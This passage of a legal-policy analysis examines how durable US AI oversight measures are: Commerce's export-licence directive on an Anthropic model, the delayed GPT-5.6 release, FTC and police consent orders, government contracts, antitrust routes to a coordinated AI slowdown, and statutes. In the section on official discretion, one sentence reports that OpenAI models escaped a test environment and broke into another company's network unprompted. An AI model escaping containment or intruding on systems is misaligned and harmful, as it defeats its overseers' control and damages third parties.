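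A company can still argue only that officials violated the Constitution or that they acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. Courts rarely accept the second argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on the export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show a violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. *Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, may not help either, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act.

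Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, and asked the judge to set the directive aside. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that the order set a dangerous precedent and that OpenAI or another company could be next, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

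Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued. On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export, so Commerce could send the same letter again on the same legal theory.

Anthropic had strong reasons to negotiate rather than sue. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it was last valued at more than $900 billion. Even with an excellent case, a lawsuit would have taken weeks, and its best products would have stayed offline during that time.

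### Commerce's account

Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in the 12 June letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When committee members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled such assessments.

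Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so Commerce could impose the requirement more easily than Anthropic could have satisfied it. An application would have gone to the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company in February and was fighting it in court. Lutnick avoided this by lifting the requirement himself.

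Anthropic's evidence makes the emergency look smaller than officials described. The company tested eight other models, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Sacks, by contrast, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings that could resolve the disagreement.

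The choice of target also raised suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials may still have acted out of real concern about the flaw, but they could not prove it with a secret letter that contained no findings.

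### GPT-5.6 and the claim of a de facto licensing system

The effects reached OpenAI within two weeks, when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but released it that day only to a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the limit a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

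CAISI then ran more tests. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration cleared the model for general release on 7 July. The public launch followed on 9 July, thirteen days late. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Kessler came close to connecting the two cases when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's June executive order.

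Within days of the shutdown, the newsletter Transformer concluded in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the United States now had a licensing system for frontier models. It called this "the worst version of one" because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. Conner later made a version of the claim for the Center for American Progress, accepting that no single step creates a licensing regime but arguing that the steps together do.

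For eighteen days, Anthropic legally needed a licence and faced prosecution if it acted without one. No law required OpenAI to wait for permission. The best evidence that other developers need permission in practice is Sacks's account, in which Anthropic refused an informal request and the government then imposed a formal control. Any developer that receives a similar request will know that refusing could lead to the same result.

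The export control system has large gaps. Export law gives Commerce power over foreign access, so a company that could reliably verify nationality could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. The regulations also generally exclude software and information that are already public, so Commerce would struggle to restrict a model whose weights anybody can download. The controls are effective against companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI because they sell access worldwide through their own servers and cannot easily separate their customers by nationality.

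### The 30 June letter as a conditional licence

Anthropic is exempt from needing a licence for Fable 5 for as long as Commerce is satisfied. The exemption works much like a conditional licence, except that the letter lacks almost everything that makes an ordinary licence secure.

Lutnick published no criteria for bringing the requirement back, whereas a nuclear plant's owner can read the grounds on which the commission may revoke its licence. "Should circumstances change" could cover a new jailbreak, a war or a change of secretary, so Anthropic could lose its exemption without breaking any promise. Outsiders do not know exactly what Anthropic promised because the detailed terms are not public. It is also hard to prove that a company has either broken or kept a commitment to work on protocols.

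Lutnick did not promise any notice, hearing or appeal, and the exemption in the export statute prevents Anthropic from demanding them under the usual rules. He set no end date, so Anthropic's commitments do not expire and Commerce never has to review whether they are working. The letter covers only Anthropic, so Google and OpenAI could release equally capable models without making the same commitments. Anthropic's customers, who lost access in June, have no right to a warning if they lose it again.

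If a commerce secretary who dislikes AI oversight takes office in January 2029, they would have no rule to repeal and no licence to amend. They could release Anthropic from its commitments in one sentence, or never ask about them. Nobody outside the government would have a realistic case against the change, and the public might not hear of it. Anthropic might keep the new classifier and continue sharing models with CAISI for its own reasons, but it would be free to stop.

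A secretary with other aims could use the same letter as a threat. If the administration wanted Anthropic to drop a lawsuit, or to change how Claude answers questions about the president, the secretary could decide that circumstances had changed and reimpose the requirement. Both models could be offline worldwide that night. Anthropic could still argue that the government was punishing it for its speech, because the export statute does not remove constitutional claims. But it would have to prove the motive, which is difficult when the letter contains no reasons. In most cases the secretary would not need to send the letter, because mentioning it in a phone call would be enough.

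The legal power to require a licence is much more durable than the arrangement with Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, whereas the 1979 law it replaced lapsed several times. Every future administration will therefore inherit the power to send these letters and the example of June 2026, but the safety commitments depend on whoever runs Commerce.

### How much discretion officials need

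The argument for a flexible power is mainly about time. An ordinary rule takes many months, and Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. If a jailbreak had turned a public model into a tool for attacking banks or power grids, Commerce could not have asked for comments first, and publishing its evidence might have taught attackers the method. A letter can also be narrow and temporary, and this one led to a specific repair in under three weeks. The need is also real. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

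Some critics of the June letter accept that the government may need the power to restrict AI models. The senators, all Democrats, want officials to be able "to act quickly when genuine risks arise". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, suggests that voluntary frameworks may need tools "with real coercive weight" behind them. It thinks this tool was badly used, however, and points out that American and British testers had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

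The critics object chiefly to the lack of standards. A developer cannot comply in advance with a threshold that officials have not published. If one narrow jailbreak justifies a shutdown, every frontier model is at risk, because nobody knows how to prevent all jailbreaks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every reported flaw, whoever reports it, which matters because the report may come from a competitor. The senators also warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns will choose Chinese models. Their main evidence is that one Chinese laboratory's shares roughly doubled after the June letter. This is suggestive, but the rise could have had other causes.

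Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) makes the related argument that the government has blunt emergency tools but no trusted process for evaluating models or responding in proportion. The June episode supports this. Anthropic's eventual remedy was a better filter, but the government's only formal instrument had cut off every customer, including those unconnected to the flaw.

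The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before a hearing, but not to leave the 30 June letter open indefinitely, because Commerce has had months since then to publish criteria. Aviation law provides for both speed and timely review. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency, but the airline can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, which must decide within 60 days.

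Commerce could do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the export control list for items that the department has not yet classified. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. The department has to publish a rule describing the item, the rule applies to every exporter, and the control expires after a year unless Commerce extends it. A later administration could still let the control lapse, but it would do so publicly. Using the category would not settle whether Commerce has any authority over people who only use a model remotely.

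## Consent orders, contracts and antitrust permissions

The Commerce Department's June 2026 arrangement with Anthropic gave the company nothing it could enforce in court. Governments make firmer promises when they settle cases, sign contracts or tell companies that they will not be prosecuted for certain conduct. Such a promise can bind the next administration, but usually only the party that received it can enforce it, and that party can also release the government from it. Whether oversight written into a settlement lasts therefore depends heavily on who else signed the settlement.

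### The Rytr order

Rytr sells a generative AI writing service that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled by accepting a consent order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commission's three Democrats approved the order on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of its two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Trump made Ferguson chairman five weeks later.

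The commission cancelled the order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). FTC consent orders normally run for twenty years, but this one lasted 53 weeks. When it was cancelled, the commission had only two members, both Republicans, because Trump had dismissed the remaining Democrats in March.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* justifies the decision mainly by faulting the original complaint. The complaint did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself or knew its customers were publishing fake reviews, and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses. The commission concluded that Rytr had broken no law and that the original order burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone. It also cited Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed it to review all its past orders and seek to change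 or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the commission's first action under that instruction.

The legal test was easy to meet. Under the FTC Act, the commission can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. It relied on the public interest, so it needed no new evidence. Most of its reasoning came from the two 2024 dissents. The original case seems to have been thin, which made it easier to dismiss. An order backed by detailed findings of harm would have forced the new majority to explain more.

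Before changing an order, the commission must normally tell the company what it plans to change and why, and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr waived those rights and agreed to the cancellation. Shoppers who read reviews, whom the order was meant to protect, had no such rights, and the FTC Act lets only those bound by an order ask an appeals court to review it.

Tightening an order is much slower because the company resists. In May 2023 the commission used the same procedure to propose barring Facebook's parent, Meta, from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta objected and sued, and the commission had not reached a decision when Biden left office.

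### Police reform agreements

A court can also enter a consent order, usually called a consent decree, which an administration cannot cancel without a judge's approval. Under a 1994 statute, the Justice Department can sue a police force that routinely violates people's rights. It sued Louisville and Minneapolis after investigations prompted by the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd, and both cities agreed to settle. The department filed the Louisville agreement in December 2024 and the Minneapolis one on 6 January 2025, two weeks before the handover. Neither judge had approved the agreement when Trump took office.

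On 21 May 2025 the Justice Department asked both courts to dismiss the cases. It also withdrew its findings against several other forces, including those of Phoenix and Memphis. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's civil rights division, argued that such consent decrees take control of policing away from local communities. The Minneapolis judge dismissed the case within a week, and another judge later dismissed the Louisville one. Both cities had wanted to settle, but neither could keep the federal government in the lawsuit.

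Baltimore got its agreement approved in time for it to last. It settled with the Justice Department in January 2017, eight days before Trump's first inauguration. His attorney general, Jeff Sessions, asked for a delay to reconsider it, but Judge James Bredar refused and approved the decree on 7 April. Sessions criticised it publicly, yet it stayed in force throughout Trump's first term. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a party that wants to end an approved decree early generally has to show the judge that facts or law have changed significantly, and a change of president is not enough. The department could still have stopped pressing Baltimore to comply, but the judge and an independent monitor were also overseeing the city's compliance.

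Minneapolis also had an agreement with the state. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights had investigated the police separately after Floyd's murder and found a pattern of race discrimination. It settled with the city in March 2023, and a state judge approved the agreement that July. The agreement covers the use of force, stops, training and discipline, and an independent evaluator reports on progress. The federal government was not a party, so its withdrawal in 2025 had no legal effect on the state agreement. The mayor, Jacob Frey, promised to carry out the federal reforms too. Where those went further than the state's, for example on people in mental health crises, residents now depend on the city's promise.

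An agency that settled with an AI developer late in 2028 would do better to have a judge sign the agreement before the inauguration than to issue it as its own order. It could also invite a state to sign. California and Delaware already hold safety commitments that OpenAI made to them when it restructured, and federal officials cannot waive those.

### What the government owes when it breaks a contract

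Contracts bind later governments because breaking them can make the government liable for damages. The leading case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), arose from the collapse of hundreds of American savings banks in the 1980s. Regulators could not afford to pay off all the depositors, so they persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones. In 1981 Glendale Federal, a California savings bank, absorbed a Florida one whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. In return, regulators let Glendale count that gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward its capital requirement and write it off over forty years.

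Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989. Glendale no longer met the capital rules and survived by raising private money. Regulators seized the savings banks of the two other companies in the case, one of them Winstar. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that regulators had promised to bear the cost if the law changed, not to keep the law the same.

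Several doctrines keep this principle narrow:

- **Unmistakable terms.** Courts will not read a contract as giving up the government's power to make law unless it does so in unmistakable language. Souter thought the rule did not apply to the banks, because paying them damages left the 1989 law fully in force.
- **Sovereign acts.** The government is not liable as a contractor for laws it makes for the general public. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925) a merchant bought silk from the army, and a wartime embargo on rail freight delayed delivery until the price had fallen. He got nothing. The defence failed in *Winstar* because Congress had aimed the 1989 law largely at the government's own promises.
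- **Authority.** An official can bind the government only with actual legal authority to do so. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947) a farmer lost his claim although a government agent had wrongly told him that his wheat was insured.
- **Termination for convenience.** Most federal purchasing contracts let the government cancel whenever it wishes. The supplier recovers the cost of its work and of winding down, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

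Suppose Commerce had promised a developer in writing that it would face no licensing requirement for ten years, and Congress then required licences for every frontier model. The developer would have to obey the new law. It might not get damages either, because the law would apply to the whole industry, and because the official who signed the promise may have lacked the power to make it.

Damages also arrive late. A trial court awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court rejected the calculation. The final award of $381 million was upheld only in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law and after the bank had merged into a larger one.

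For oversight, the bigger problem is that damages go to the contractor. Suppose Commerce hires an outside firm in 2028 to place safety evaluators inside a developer for five years, and a new commerce secretary cancels the contract in February 2029. The firm would recover its costs, the developer would probably not object, and the public would lose the inspections without compensation. A court would be unlikely to order the work to continue, because contract claims above $10,000 generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can rarely order the government to perform. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court relied on that division to let the Education Department stop paying teacher-training grants while states sued.

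The prospect of paying might still make officials hesitate, but the Treasury pays most judgments against the government from a permanent fund. Agencies must repay the fund for judgments on ordinary purchasing contracts, though the secretary who cancelled the contract has often left office by then.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to restrict the government by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for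 suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

A company that relies on contract terms can refuse to supply a customer that rejects them. But a government can punish the refusal in ways that an ordinary customer can't, and in this case the punishment could also affect Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. So far it has won one case and lost the other. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer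 reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. A promise that Claude will not guide autonomous weapons is stronger if Anthropic can enforce it technically, by training the model to refuse or by cutting off access. But the court's reasoning implies that this ability can also justify blacklisting the supplier.

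Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove the punishment. No court can make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon can turn to suppliers that ask for less. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that OpenAI was renegotiating its own terms with the Pentagon in early March. Altman promised then not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". His promise has the same weakness as Anthropic's terms, because the Pentagon can end the relationship if it objects. A new defense secretary in 2029 could lift the designation and accept Anthropic's conditions, but a later one could reject them again.

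### The request for permission to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

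The middle step creates a legal problem because the companies compete. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that Amodei, in a footnote, suggested solving it "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

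Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Any company may slow down by itself, but if four rivals agree to slow down together, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal whatever the reason. Safety may be no defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), written before Amodei's essay, states in its summary that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Lawfare, the legal site that published Felstead's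 paper, has also called coordinated pausing a hard case.

Much safety cooperation is less risky than that. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even projects with clear benefits.

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an injunction. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built the complaint almost entirely from public statements and did not call the safety concerns fake. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on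 AI risks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. Asking openly for permission may therefore leave a company worse off than keeping quiet.

Officials were unenthusiastic. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer could have a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

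### Three routes to permission

Companies that want to cooperate already have three legal routes, and these differ in how well they would survive a change of government.

| | Defense Production Act, section 708 | Research venture notification | Justice Department review letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chairman, once the president has started the process | Nobody; the companies notify both agencies | The Antitrust Division |
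| What the government publishes | The agreement and notices of meetings | The members' names and the venture's aims | The request and the reply, minus confidential parts |
| How it ends | After five years unless renewed, or earlier if the government ends it | When the members end it | Whenever the department changes its mind |
| Protection for past conduct | A defence in antitrust suits over acts that followed the agreement | Single instead of triple damages, for activities the companies notified | None against private or state suits |

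Section 708 is the only one of the three routes that would reliably protect a company in 2029 for pacing with its rivals in 2027. It lets the president authorise competitors to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, provided the attorney general finds that no less restrictive arrangement would reasonably work. If the government later ends the agreement, companies lose protection only for what they do afterwards. Unlike most of the act, the section has no expiry date, and agreements under it can last. Shipping companies have had one with the government on carrying military cargo in emergencies since the 1990s.

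A primer published on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, lists two uses in Trump's second term, for munitions and for nuclear fuel, and finds no published court decision on how far the protection extends. Both uses were meant to increase supply. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be an odd use of a law on industrial mobilisation, although the government could argue that uncontrolled AI agents threaten national defence. Companies cannot start the process themselves, so they would need a president who wants a slowdown.

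The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is easier to use. Companies have 90 days after signing to notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture. Courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason and cannot award triple damages for conduct covered by the notice. This protection is the hardest of the three to revoke because it doesn't depend on an approval that a later official could withdraw. But the act excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, except where needed to protect the venture's secrets. Several developers could therefore study alignment together, but the act would not cover a promise not to train the next model.

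A review letter is the weakest of these options. A company describes its plan, and the Antitrust Division replies that it does or does not currently intend to sue. The division can clear a plan within days, as it did in April 2020 when medical suppliers proposed cooperating on protective equipment. It can still sue later, although it notes in its regulations that it has never brought a criminal case after a company had made full disclosure. Private plaintiffs can also sue for damages up to four years after the harm, regardless of the letter. Companies that began pacing under a letter in 2027 could still be sued in 2030, and a new division head could withdraw the letter from January 2029. Cautious lawyers might tell them to stop well before the 2028 election.

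Informal approval is less reliable than any of these. In the 1930s federal officials encouraged oil companies to stabilise the petrol market, and the companies bought up surplus petrol. The government then prosecuted them for fixing prices. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions and held that officials' knowledge and approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had set a formal procedure for granting it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. Under that ruling, Trump's public support for the accord does not protect those meetings from antitrust law.

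### Guidance that agencies have withdrawn

Agencies can also publish guidance on what they consider lawful without granting formal permission. One possible model, according to a second article on Mondaq, is the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Woodward has said he is considering updating the statement to cover AI. According to the article, however, the model fits reports of attacks and flaws much better than agreements on release dates or training budgets.

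Antitrust guidance has a poor record of lasting. In February 2023 Biden's Justice Department withdrew three health care policy statements, the oldest from 1993, on how hospitals and insurers could share information safely. The FTC withdrew its copies that July. On 11 December 2024 both agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without publishing a replacement. Ferguson, who became FTC chairman weeks later, dissented and objected to the timing. Companies that wanted to cooperate on AI safety in 2026 therefore had less general guidance to rely on than two years earlier.

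Individual letters change too. In 2015 the Antitrust Division cleared a patent policy at IEEE, an engineering standards body. Trump's first administration issued a supplement in September 2020 that undercut the clearance, and Biden's officials removed the supplement from the list of review letters the following spring. Personnel can change even without an election. Gail Slater, Omeed Assefi and Woodward led the division in turn during 2026. Assefi told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

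In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One preferred guidance partly because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it once it is out of date. A company deciding whether to hold back a model worth billions would probably see that flexibility as a reason not to rely on guidance.

### Who gains from an exemption

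Ferguson compared combining regulation with an antitrust exemption to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest developers from new rivals. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed an exemption to "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Democrats who had led antitrust enforcement also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, argued that existing law already permits real safety work. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among members of Congress and smaller technology companies.

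The critics are right that companies have an interest in an agreement to slow down. Each signatory could spend less on training without fear of losing its place to the others, while customers would wait longer for better products. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that costly rules would crush newcomers, and notes that Anthropic is paying its new evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which a startup could not afford.

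But the moat argument fits regulation better than it fits a voluntary slowdown. If only the leaders slow down, everyone else can catch up. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could lose their lead in a six-month pause unless Meta joined. Incumbents gain a moat if the rules also bind their rivals, and Amodei asked for such rules next.

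*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the proposal includes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Such a law would last longer than a review letter and would largely remove the need for an antitrust waiver, because companies that each obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another.

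Sacks replied that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but companies making many small custom models cannot. Congress could partly address this by applying the law only above a threshold of capability or spending. Safety advocates object that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a threshold that exempts startups would leave some of the risk unregulated.

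## What an act of Congress secures and what it leaves to the president

The federal law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be much harder to cancel than a review letter or a contract, because neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. But most statutes depend on officials to carry them out, and the president controls most of those officials. In 2025 Trump left one law unenforced and stopped most of the work of an agency that Congress had created, without Congress repealing either statute.

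### What repeal takes

Repealing a statute takes the same steps as passing one. Both chambers must pass a bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and neither party has held that many seats since February 2010. The rules that make an AI law hard to pass in 2027 would therefore also make it hard to repeal after 2029. If Republicans won the White House and the House in 2028, repealing the law would still require sixteen more Senate seats than they will hold in January 2027, or help from Democrats.

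The Senate's 60-vote rule does not fully protect a law from later changes. A majority of senators can change the rule, as they did for nominations in 2013 and 2017, and budget bills need only a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. In July 2017 Senate Republicans fell one vote short of using reconciliation to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. That December they used it to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, though the Act's requirement to have insurance remained. Senators could try the same with the fines in an AI law, although Senate rules restrict the use of reconciliation for changes that affect the budget only incidentally.

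The AI measures with the broadest support mostly impose duties on companies. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that large developers and safety advocates both back disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win enough votes to override a veto, but doubts that rules strong enough to slow developers down would. Companies would owe these duties whoever was president, so the measures that could pass most easily are also fairly hard for a president to neglect.

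### The TikTok law

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. From 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies could not serve TikTok unless the sale had happened. The fine was up to $5,000 for each of TikTok's about 170 million American users, so a single company could in theory owe $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Apple and Google removed the app when the law took effect, and TikTok went offline for less than a day.

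On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way, with binding agreements. Trump did not certify this, but he renewed the pause four times, until 23 January 2026. No court ordered him to enforce the law in that time.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new company, which the law allows, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to it. Critics object that the law forbids the two companies to cooperate on running such an algorithm. But Congress let the president decide whether a sale met the law's requirements, and Trump had approved this one.

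Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law and that the Justice Department was irrevocably giving up any claims against them. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores on 13 February 2025. One of the better reasons to think a legal duty can outlast a lax administration is that a later one can still collect penalties for old breaches, and Bondi's letters weaken that reason. A future attorney general might argue that Bondi had no power to waive a law for companies that were openly breaking it, but the companies would reply that they had relied on her written assurances. Apple and Google evidently thought the risk was acceptable, even though the fines could in theory have exceeded their yearly revenue.

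Few companies train frontier models, so an attorney general could quickly send similar letters to all of them. The TikTok law was easy to suspend because only one official could enforce it.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to write and enforce rules on consumer finance. On 7 February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, its acting head. Within three days Vought told staff to stop examining banks, pause investigations and do no work without permission. He also closed the headquarters and told the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau, that he needed no money for the next quarter. That month the bureau dropped a case accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest, though New York's attorney general filed a similar one in May.

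The staff union and several consumer groups sued, and on 28 March Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked what she found to be an attempt to dismantle the bureau. In April the bureau sent dismissal notices to about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but court orders stopped those too. In August an appeals court panel sided with the administration, 2–1. It held that employees had to take their complaints to civil service bodies and that the other plaintiffs could challenge only specific, final decisions. The panel thought those plaintiffs had instead pieced together a general decision to shut the bureau from many smaller acts. The full appeals court set that ruling aside in December 2025 and agreed to rehear the case, so Jackson's injunction stayed in force.

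Vought could also close the bureau without dismissing anybody by letting its money run out. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022. Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December. In January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

The lawsuit preserved the bureau but not most of its work. A judge could stop mass dismissals, but could not tell officials which banks to examine or make them bring back the Capital One case. States and school districts did worse in a similar case against the Education Department. In July 2025, while they were still suing, the Supreme Court let the department go ahead with dismissing nearly 1,400 people, which helped to halve its staff.

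An AI regulator would be more fragile than either body, because it would depend on a few people who could earn far more at the companies they test. If thirty of them resigned after being told to do nothing for two months, an injunction could not bring them back.

### Dismissing the people in charge

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by creating commissions whose members he could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 2020 the Court struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so Trump could remove the director in February 2025 without giving a reason.

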